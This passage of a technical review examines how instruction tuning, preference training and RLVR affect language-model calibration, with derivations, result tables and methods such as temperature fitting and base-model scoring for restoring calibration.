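| Jang and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Distance from a stated distribution | Worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Probability of a single token | Usually worse, depending on the data |
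| Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rescaled perplexity of each option | Slightly to much worse on four-option questions |

### Narrow data and repeated training

Instruction datasets are much smaller and narrower than pretraining text, and developers may train on them for several passes. A tuned model can therefore become overconfident in the same way as many image classifiers, which are trained past the point where loss on new examples starts to rise.

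Zhu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They tuned models on two datasets: Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, and 11,000 exchanges from OpenAssistant, for which thousands of volunteers wrote the text. With equal amounts of data, Alpaca harmed calibration more. In almost all settings, calibration got worse as training went on. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after the first pass through the data, but its calibration then deteriorated quickly.

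Calibration worsened less when Zhu and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, and further passes over the data often changed the calibration error by only about 0.001. An adapter has less capacity to fit the quirks of a small data set, so this result also points to overfitting as the cause of the worse calibration.

They suggest that Alpaca was more harmful because its examples are so alike, and they found that its answers cluster more tightly in meaning than OpenAssistant's. But they did not vary diversity on its own, so the quality or style of the answers could also be responsible. Machine-written data alone can't ruin calibration, since the dialogues used to tune Zephyr were also machine-written.

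The study found that RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration further, which seems to conflict with the DPO result in the Mistral lineage. However, the RLHF stage also used LoRA, and it started from a model whose calibration had already worsened during instruction tuning. Either could have hidden an effect.

Data can't explain all the variation between studies, because the same data affect different models very differently. Huang and colleagues tuned each of their three base models on OpenHermes and, separately, on a mixture called Tulu 3. The average calibration errors on GlobalMMLU, the four-option test, were:

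| Model | Base | After OpenHermes | After Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

With OpenHermes, the error rose by 0.266 for Gemma but by 0.012 for Mistral. The Mistral result is close to what Nakkiran and colleagues found with class mass in another version of that model, so part of the disagreement may be due to the choice of base model. Gemma is by far the smallest of the three, but with one model of each kind, the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of other differences.

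Huang and colleagues found that confidence also rose in languages that the instruction data did not contain. In Yoruba, for instance, the tuned model became more confident but no more accurate. They suggest that tuning makes a model's internal representations of different questions more alike. If so, high confidence learned on English questions could spread to questions on which the model is mostly guessing. They did not test this mechanism directly.

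### Questions the model could already answer

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes poor calibration after fine-tuning to overlap between the fine-tuning data and what the model already learned in pretraining, which makes the model overconfident.

A simple case shows how this can happen even without repeated training. Suppose that a model has a confidence of 0.80 on every question, that each question has two possible answers, and that the model is right on 80 percent of questions in general. The instruction set happens to contain only questions it gets right. Raising its confidence to 0.95 has these effects:

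| | Confidence 0.80 | Confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the instruction set (nats) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Loss on questions in general (nats) | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Training on the instruction set rewards the change, and the model becomes overconfident by 0.15 elsewhere. It could avoid this only by distinguishing the questions in the instruction set from the others. The loss is proper in both rows, and the miscalibration comes from an unrepresentative selection of questions. The result therefore does not contradict the theory, which guarantees calibration only on the training distribution.

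This account also predicts that tuning on questions the model can't answer causes less overconfidence. Such tuning may create other problems, because it trains the model to state facts it has no way of knowing.

### A different target

Instruction tuning also changes whose answers the model imitates. The reference answers now come from a few careful annotators or another language model, rather than from everyone who wrote about the subject in the pretraining data.

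Post-training on answers from more knowledgeable writers can make a model overconfident if it learns to be as certain as they are without learning what they know. This can happen when the set of examples is small and the model partly memorises it. The writers' greater knowledge does not cause overconfidence by itself. If they always know the answer but the model can predict it only 70 percent of the time, log loss on new questions of the same kind is still lowest when the model's confidence is 0.70.

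A change of target could also explain why instruction tuning harms sampling from a stated distribution. If an instruction set contains requests for a random number, the people who wrote the replies may have favoured certain numbers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, 78 percent of the replies were 42. A model tuned on replies like these would minimise its log loss by giving 42 just as often. It would then be calibrated to its instruction data but far from the distribution stated in the prompt. This would reconcile the OLMo 2 results with the theory, but someone would have to check whether the OLMo 2 instruction data contain such replies.

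### The chat format

Tuned models usually receive their prompts in a chat template, which marks the user's message and the assistant's reply. Base models don't, so the format could be responsible for some of the difference between them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two on MMLU by testing tuned models both with and without the template. The errors below are ECEs computed over all four options:

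| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the error by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027. The template accounted for about half of the increase in the smaller Llama model but almost none in the smaller Qwen model. The tuned models are finished releases, so "instruction tuning" in this study covers all of their post-training. The results show that the template is a minor cause of the increase, but they do not separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages.

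Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that the template matters because models are more confident in answers presented as their own. They showed a model the same answer either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message, and asked whether it was correct. Confidence, measured by P(True), was 0.158 higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's reply. This may not explain the errors in the table, where the model chooses a letter instead of judging an existing answer. When confidence was measured by P(True), the template lowered the calibration error in three of the six tuned models and raised it in the other three.

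The sampling task gives a second estimate of how much format matters. Jang and colleagues first tested the tuned models in their chat format, and later with the same three-example prompt as the base models. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the distance was almost the same in both formats, 0.321 and 0.317. For the Qwen2.5 instruct model, it was 0.540 in the chat format and 0.459 with the three-example prompt, still more than twice the base model's distance.

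### Different measures of confidence

Instruction tuning can change the wording of answers without changing the class masses. In the earlier example, a model put a mass of 0.9 on Paris, split between two wordings with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose that after tuning it always answers in the same style, with probability 0.9 on "The capital is Paris." and 0.1 on "The capital is London." A measure based on the probability of the most likely string would show confidence rising from 0.5 to 0.9, although semantic confidence in Paris is still 0.9.

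This could account for much of the conflict between the Mistral result, which uses class mass, and Tan and colleagues' result for OLMo 2 after SFT. It can't account for Zhu and colleagues' multiple-choice results, because each answer there is a single letter with no alternative wordings, so instruction tuning did move probability between answers.

The choice of measure matters less for finished models. Tan and colleagues tested instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families on TriviaQA with four measures: average token probability, P(True), stated confidence and semantic entropy. All twelve calibration errors were between 0.17 and 0.36.

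The choice of calibration measure can matter more for base models, which affects how much damage post-training appears to do. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, the calibration errors were 0.17 to 0.52, although the models' letter probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Measured by stated confidence, calibration was already poor before post-training damaged it.

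Overfitting to a small or unrepresentative set of examples is the best-supported explanation for real damage from instruction tuning. It is consistent with the error growing as training is repeated, with LoRA protecting against the damage, and with the damage being slight in cases like Mistral. A direct test would measure class mass on open-ended questions at every OLMo 2 checkpoint, using the same prompt each time, and would repeat the instruction tuning with one pass over the data and with several.

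## How reward-based training moves probability between answers

Instruction tuning can damage calibration when its examples are few or unrepresentative, but it still minimizes log loss, so enough varied data should limit the damage. Preference optimization and RLVR replace log loss with a reward. The distribution that maximizes this reward is often miscalibrated, even with unlimited data and a perfect judge of correctness.

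### One uncertain answer under log loss and under a reward

Suppose a model faces many questions with two candidate answers each. The first answer is right on 60 percent of the questions and the second on 40 percent, and nothing in the questions helps the model to tell the two groups apart. It therefore gives the first answer the same mass $q$ every time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected log loss and the expected reward are

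$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q), \qquad R(q) = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

| Mass on the first answer | Log loss (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.60 |

Log loss is lowest when the first answer has a mass of 0.60, where the model is calibrated. The reward rises linearly with that mass, so it is highest when the first answer has all of it. The model then has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.60. Its most common answer is right on 60 percent of the questions, as it was before training, so the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. Single samples are right more often only because the model no longer gives the second answer.

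Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from the second answer to the first lowers the log loss by $\varepsilon\,(0.6/q - 0.4/(1-q))$, which falls to zero at $q = 0.6$, but it raises the reward by $0.2\,\varepsilon$ at every value of $q$. With more than two answers, the reward is likewise highest when all the probability is on the answer that is most often right.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, in general, without any penalty, expected reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent it. Even a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would be highest for a model that produced only the best text.

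This is why Nakkiran and colleagues predict good calibration only for models trained with log loss, although their theory does not rule it out after reward-based training.

Training approaches the collapsed optimum more and more slowly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for the gradient when a model chooses among a fixed set of options. Each option's gradient is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the example, the gradient for the first answer is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.52), or 0.048, when its probability is 0.60, but only 0.002 when its probability is 0.99. The gradient stays positive, so confidence keeps rising, but it can still be well below 1 at the end of a short training run.

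Many RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of eight answers are right, the advantage is 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the question has no effect on the model. A model that always gives the same wrong answer can therefore remain fully confident in it.

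### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions that appeared in the test of whether models can predict their own answers. For a given question, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_z p(z)\, r(z) - \beta \sum_z p(z) \ln \frac{p(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model, $p$ is the trained model, $r(z)$ is the reward for the string $z$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

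$$p^*(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(z)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_z p(z) \ln \frac{p(z)}{p^*(z)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

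This is the exponential tilt from the theory of semantic calibration, with $\mu(z) = r(z)/\beta$. In that theory, the best tilt makes confidence match accuracy. In reward-based training, the reward and $\beta$ determine the tilt, so the resulting confidence may not match accuracy.

Adding up the strings in each semantic class gives the new class masses:

$$\pi^*(k) = \frac{\pi_0(k)\, m_k}{\sum_j \pi_0(j)\, m_j}, \qquad m_k = \sum_{z \in k} \frac{p_0(z)}{\pi_0(k)}\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

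The factor $m_k$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the wordings in class $k$, weighted by how often the starting model uses each one. Suppose three classes have masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every wording in the first class earns $2\beta$ more than any other text:

| Class | Old mass | Factor | Product | New mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.917 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.062 |
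| Third | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.021 |

If the starting model was calibrated and training added no knowledge, the first answer is still right on 60 percent of such questions, so the model is now overconfident by about 0.32. Halving $\beta$ without changing the rewards would square the factor and raise the confidence to 0.99. The penalty keeps the model from putting all its probability on one answer, but it does not preserve calibration.

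Real training may not reach this optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent it exactly, which is plausible because the model has to reweight whole answers by adjusting probabilities one token at a time. Developers can also limit the distance from the starting model by stopping early instead of using an explicit penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the formal result probably does not hold in that case, though it still suggests how training behaves. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the change than its size.

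### When calibration survives

Class masses stay the same if the average factor is equal for every class. For example, a reward for complete sentences makes "The capital is Paris" more likely relative to "Paris". If the model uses complete sentences at the same rate for every possible answer, the reward changes only how it words its answers.

Calibration can also survive a change in the answers' probabilities if the reward carries the right amount of new evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The update is correct if the ratio of $e^{r/\beta}$ for two answers equals their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is when the first answer is right than when the second is.

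Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an imperfect fact-checker approves the first answer on 80 percent of the questions where it is right and 20 percent of those where the second is right. Among 1,000 such questions, the checker approves the first answer 480 times correctly and 80 times wrongly, so approved answers are right 86 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, and multiplying the first probability by 4 and rescaling also gives 0.86, so the updated model is calibrated on the approved questions.

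This requires a reward difference of exactly $\beta \ln 4$. Halving $\beta$ while keeping the same rewards would raise the factor to 16 and the confidence to 0.96, but the answers would still be right 86 percent of the time. The usual procedure does not set $\beta$ according to the strength of the evidence.

The model must also learn to predict the checker's verdict from the question. Suppose the reward difference favours the first answer by $\beta \ln 4$ after an approval and the other answer by the same amount after a rejection. If the model can't predict the verdict, it can respond only to the average difference over all 1,000 questions, which favours the first answer by $0.17\beta$. Its confidence then rises from 0.60 to 0.64 on every question, while its accuracy stays at 0.60. Accurate evidence during training can therefore still cause overconfidence if the model doesn't learn which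 questions each verdict applies to.

### From a slight preference to near certainty

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a model trained on pairs of answers, in which people marked one answer as better. The loss for such a pair, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) give it in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\bigr)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the difference in reward into a probability. This is a log loss for predicting people's choices. If 60 percent of people prefer the first of two answers, the loss is lowest when the reward difference is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

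Training a language model on that reward raises the factor of 1.5 to the power $1/\beta$. If both answers start with equal masses, the results are:

| $\beta$ | Factor for the first answer | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 0.98 |

DPO has the same optimum. It uses the same loss on pairs but defines the reward as $\beta \ln (p/p_0)$, so it can train the language model directly. Its loss is therefore proper for predicting which answer people prefer, but not for the answer's probability. A model can correctly predict that 60 percent of people prefer one answer and still give that answer 98 percent of the time. If each pair appears with only one person's choice, the loss can keep falling as the preferred answer's share approaches 1.

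In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term preference collapse for a model that favours an answer more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)} > P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

The left side is the preferred answer's share of the probability the model gives to the two answers, and the right side is the share of people who prefer that answer. Xiao and colleagues propose that this tendency spreads from preference pairs to multiple-choice questions, making the model put nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong.

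Three DPO models correctly answered 62 to 63 percent of a mixture of general, medical and elementary science questions, with calibration errors between 0.156 and 0.201. On a separate set of science questions, their calibration errors were between 0.121 and 0.133.

These results show overconfidence after DPO, but they don't establish preference collapse as its cause. A direct test would vary how strongly a model exaggerates known preferences and check whether its calibration error changes too. Xiao and colleagues also chose notably badly calibrated models and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B model partly because its calibration was decent, so the errors are not typical of all tuned models.

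### Rewards for confident wording

Reward models can also favour answers that sound certain. Leng and colleagues showed this with RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to some copies of an answer and "Confidence: 2" to others, choosing the numbers at random from a high and a low range. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copies higher, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. A DPO model used as a reward model had the same bias.

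The bias could change how models state their confidence. Leng and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, to compare two models before and after preference training. The models stated a range of confidence levels before this training, but mostly chose levels near the top of the scale after it.

Higher stated confidence did not always come with higher calibration error. Leng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and tested them on six question sets, with and without reasoning. They summarise the result as worse calibration, but for Llama 3 8B the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell in nine of twelve cases. For Mistral 7B answering directly, it rose on five of six question sets, but by less than 0.02.

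The Llama results on GSM8K with reasoning show how this can happen. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.74, and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 0.985 to 0.996, and the ECE fell because accuracy rose far more than confidence did.

One of their control experiments is a better test of the reward model's bias. In ordinary PPO training, the prompts did not request confidence scores, so the reward model had none to favour. In the control, a quarter of the single-turn prompts requested a score, and the same biased reward model rated the replies. For Llama, the ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in nine of twelve cases. On CommonsenseQA with reasoning, for example, it was 0.265 instead of 0.177. For Mistral, the differences were smaller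 and went in both directions.

A reward for confident wording doesn't change class masses if the model adds "I'm certain" equally often to every answer. But models may hedge more when they give their less likely answers. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a mass of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, and writes half of its "Paris" answers without hedging but only a tenth of its "Lyon" answers. If unhedged text earns an extra $2\beta$, the average factors are 4.19 for "Paris" and 1.64 for "Lyon". The mass on "Paris" rises to 0.79, although the reward does not depend on the city. Leng and colleagues measured only stated confidence, so their results don't show how often this happens.

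### Which distributions are optimal under RLVR

RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker, so wording and tone earn no reward by themselves. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that overconfidence is still a structural consequence of RLVR. They state that without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct trajectory (one complete response, including its reasoning).

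On a question with a known right answer, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct trajectories. A model that divides all its probability among a thousand correct solutions therefore gets an expected reward of 1, the same as a model that always writes one of them. The proof by Ma and colleagues relies on a theorem that at least one optimum puts all the probability on a single trajectory. The claim that every optimum does so is too strong, and they acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct trajectories achieves the same reward.

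The claim can be restated for semantic classes:

- If the model can identify the right answer, every optimum gives that class a mass of 1, divided in any way among its wordings and chains of reasoning. Confidence and accuracy are both 1, so the model is calibrated.
- If it can't distinguish between questions with different right answers, every optimum puts all the mass on the class that is most often right. Confidence is 1, but accuracy is only the frequency with which that class is right.
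- If several classes are tied for most often right, any division of the mass among them is optimal. The reward does not favour the calibrated division, but it doesn't penalise it either.

Overconfidence at the optimum is therefore 1 minus the accuracy of the top answer, which is large for hard trivia and small for easy mathematics. In the earlier GSM8K example, random slips keep confidence at 0.60 even though accuracy is 0.98. Putting all the probability on the most common answer would raise the expected reward from about 0.60 to 0.98 and reduce the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.02. RLVR can thus correct underconfidence caused by slips while creating overconfidence where the model lacks knowledge.

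New questions are another source of error. Ma and colleagues point out that a model nearly certain of its answers to the training questions will also be nearly certain on similar ones, where a small change in the question can make the same answer wrong. The reward on the training questions gives no information about these mistakes.

They also try to prove that raising accuracy conflicts with improving calibration whenever a model is overconfident. Their proof assumes that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so training toward right answers also raises confidence. But it ignores how rising accuracy affects calibration error. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a training step that raises confidence by 0.02 and accuracy by 0.03 makes the model less overconfident. The proof therefore supports the claim that confidence will rise, but not that calibration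 will worsen.

### Measured changes after RLVR

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy only in bins where confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The overconfidence figures of 0.312 and 0.362 don't fit the rest of the results. By definition, the overconfidence measure can't exceed the ordinary ECE, which counts the same gaps and any others, but the reported average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 after training. The paper also presents the two overconfidence figures as results for the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but they match the averages over five tests. Its results table gives a rise from 0.431 to 0.505 for the AIME.

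Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. For a 500-token solution, this product could be 0.88 only if the average token had a probability of about 0.9997. The reported values are more likely to be averages per token or to cover only the final answer. In either case, they are not class masses, and they can rise when a model starts reasoning in a more predictable style.

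Even taken at face value, these confidence values don't imply worse calibration. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 27.5 to 42.5 percent while confidence rose by about ten percentage points, so the average gap between the two shrank. The ECE based on token probabilities fell on all five mathematics tests. In further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the ECE fell in nine of ten cases.

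Two other studies from 2026 tested models both on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained three instruct models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts, and tested them on that set and three others. They sampled 16 answers per question and used the entropy score $\exp(-H)$ as the confidence. The ECE changed as follows:

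| Study | Starting model | Confidence measure | Same kind of question | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Token probabilities | 0.311 to 0.248 | |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Stated confidence | 0.344 to 0.315 | 0.469 to 0.515 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Entropy score | 0.295 to 0.257 | 0.132 to 0.162 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Entropy score | 0.305 to 0.301 | 0.244 to 0.243 |
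| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Entropy score | 0.256 to 0.253 | 0.182 to 0.190 |

The calibration error fell in every case on the kind of question used in training. On other questions, it rose in three of four cases and barely changed in the fourth. These changes partly cancel when averaged over all four of Yu and colleagues' question sets, so the overall ECE hardly changed: from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral.

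Changes in accuracy explain much of this pattern. In the study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, accuracy after training rose from 59 to 64 percent in mathematics but fell from 45 to 44 percent elsewhere. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence rose in both areas, by about two percentage points in mathematics and three elsewhere. In Yu and colleagues' study, the Llama model's accuracy similarly rose from 0.19 to 0.31 on HotpotQA, but its average across the other three datasets stayed at about 0.49.

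Of the three sets of results, Yu and colleagues' come closest to measuring semantic calibration, because they grouped the sampled answers by meaning. But their entropy score is usually lower than the top class mass, and they compared it with the accuracy of single samples instead of the accuracy of the most common answer. Their overall result also depends somewhat on the confidence measure. With four other ways of calculating confidence from the same samples, the average ECE rose in eight of twelve cases, by at most 0.04.

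They also point out that sixteen identical wrong answers earn the same correctness reward as sixteen different ones, although the first set indicates high confidence and the second low confidence. The reward therefore gives the model no direct incentive to spread probability across different answers when it doesn't know the right one.

None of these RLVR experiments started from a base model. Qwen3-8B, which Ma and colleagues call their base model, had already been post-trained. All the starting models in the table were poorly calibrated, with errors between 0.13 and 0.47. The experiments therefore show how additional RLVR affects poorly calibrated models, but they don't test whether it would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated.

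### How far answers collapse in practice

RLVR does not always reduce a model to one answer per question. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward and sampled three answers per question. In one test, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to guess. On average, 59 percent of the answers in each set of three were distinct, compared with the 33 percent expected if all three were the same.

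In a second test, the model had to diagnose a patient from their symptoms, and several diagnoses could count as correct. In this test, 62 percent of the answers were distinct. These figures show that a training run of ordinary length can end far from the theoretical optimum, but not how much variety the model lost, because Puri and colleagues don't report the same measurement from before training.

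For fully trained reasoning models, the frequency of the most common answer is a more direct test of calibration than token probabilities or stated confidence. In the results described earlier, instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K, while Claude Opus 4.6 was badly overconfident on SimpleQA's hard factual questions.

One would expect this contrast if training concentrates a model's answers whether or not it knows the facts. The models are accurate enough to justify high confidence on easy mathematics, but not on hard factual questions. However, these models have been through several kinds of post-training, so the results can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

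Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to a well-calibrated base model. Throughout training, they would sample answers at temperature 1 and measure the total probability of each group of answers with the same meaning. The questions should be ones the model can answer without reasoning, because base models are poorly calibrated when they reason. If the analysis of the reward is right, confidence should rise on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the model should become most overconfident where its accuracy improves least. Confidence should rise less in a second run with a KL penalty.

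## Whether the lost calibration can be recovered

Reward-based training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without adding to the model's knowledge. The resulting overconfidence is easy to correct if it is about the same size on every question. It is harder to correct if confidence no longer separates the questions the model can answer from those it can't, because the correction then needs information from elsewhere, such as the base model or further training.

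### Changing the temperature

The simplest correction is a higher temperature. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and post-training in effect cubes and rescales them to 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. A temperature of 3 restores the original values exactly. It does so on every question if post-training raised the probabilities to the same power each time.

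Changing the temperature can't change how the answers rank, because raising two numbers to the same positive power leaves the larger one larger. If post-training turned the probabilities into 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, a high temperature could lower the second answer's probability towards one third, but it couldn't make the first answer the most likely again. The model can still be calibrated, because calibration concerns the answer it now gives. If the second answer is right half the time, a temperature that lowers its probability to 0.50 would calibrate it.

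A single temperature cannot restore calibration when questions with the same probabilities need different corrections. For example, a tuned model might assign probability 0.95 to one of two answers on every question, but be right on 90 percent of familiar questions and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. Any single temperature gives both groups the same confidence, so it cannot match both accuracies. Reward-based training can easily cause this problem because it adds to each answer's log probability an amount proportional to that answer's reward, whereas changing the temperature multiplies all the log probabilities by one number.

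Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions with known answers, using average token probability as the confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and from 0.453 to 0.046 on Natural Questions. But the right correction depends on the questions. When they fitted a temperature on one question set and used it on another, the error was 0.089 higher on average than when both sets were the same.

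### Fitting a temperature without labels

Known answers are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's probabilities instead. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), applies to multiple-choice questions. It chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities $q_i$ closest to the base model's probabilities $p_i$:

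$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{x \in A} \sum_i p_i(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x;\tau)}$$

The set $A$ contains only the questions on which both models choose the same option. On the other questions, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer from the one the tuned model chose. Suppose these make up 30 percent of all questions, and the base model is right on 30 percent of them and the tuned model on 45 percent. If the tuned model used the base model's calibrated confidence, it would be underconfident by 0.15 on these questions.

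Questions on which the tuned and base models disagree also distort the temperature fit. If there are two options and the tuned model gives option A 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.30, raising the temperature always brings the two closer but never takes A below 0.50, so the best temperature for that question is infinite. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that this happens whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. That is true for two options but not always for more. For example, if the tuned model gives A 0.73, B 0.27 and C and D about 0.00003 each, while the base model gives A 0.20, B 0.78 and C and D 0.01 each, the best temperature is about 3.4, because a much higher one would put too much probability on C and D.

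Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, derive the exact condition for the best temperature to be finite. The tuned model must, on average, give higher scores (log probabilities) to the options that the base model favours than to options in general. They also question whether to discard every example on which the two models disagree. In their tests, the median disagreement rate was 29 percent on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 47 percent on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Adding back about half of these examples improved calibration, but adding back all of them at full weight removed much of the benefit.

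SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. The first factor is the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice, divided by its probability for its own favourite. The second is the average of the same ratio in one or more other base models. If the base model gives its favourite 0.50 and the tuned model's choice 0.40, the first factor is 0.80. If the second factor is 0.50, the question counts for 0.40 of an agreement. The average calibration errors were:

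| Question set | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (12 models) | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA (7 models) | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Adjusting one number thus removes most of the calibration error on multiple-choice questions, so much of the damage there is fairly uniform overconfidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070 using Gemma 3 12B, another developer's base model, as the reference. The reference only has to provide a rough estimate of how confident a model should be on such questions, so the improvement doesn't show that the base model's own probabilities survive inside the tuned model.

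These results don't carry over directly to class mass. Luo, Wang and colleagues handled open-ended questions by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and adjusting the probability of "Yes". To change class mass, the temperature has to be applied to every token, and a high temperature can ruin the text before it restores the right spread of meanings. Raising the observed frequencies to a power instead has no effect when all 50 samples are identical, because the estimated mass is 1 and stays 1.

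When collapse is severe, correcting it requires a higher temperature than OpenAI's interface allows. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from stated distributions, the log probabilities of its two leading options differed by 3.75 to more than 16 nats. With a gap of 14 nats, a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17. The interface's maximum is 2, at which the second option would still have a probability below 0.001.

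### Scoring the answer with the base model

A second approach leaves the tuned model's answer alone and takes only the confidence from the base model. In the first version of BaseCal, Tan and colleagues' method, the tuned model writes an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. The base model then reads the question and the answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

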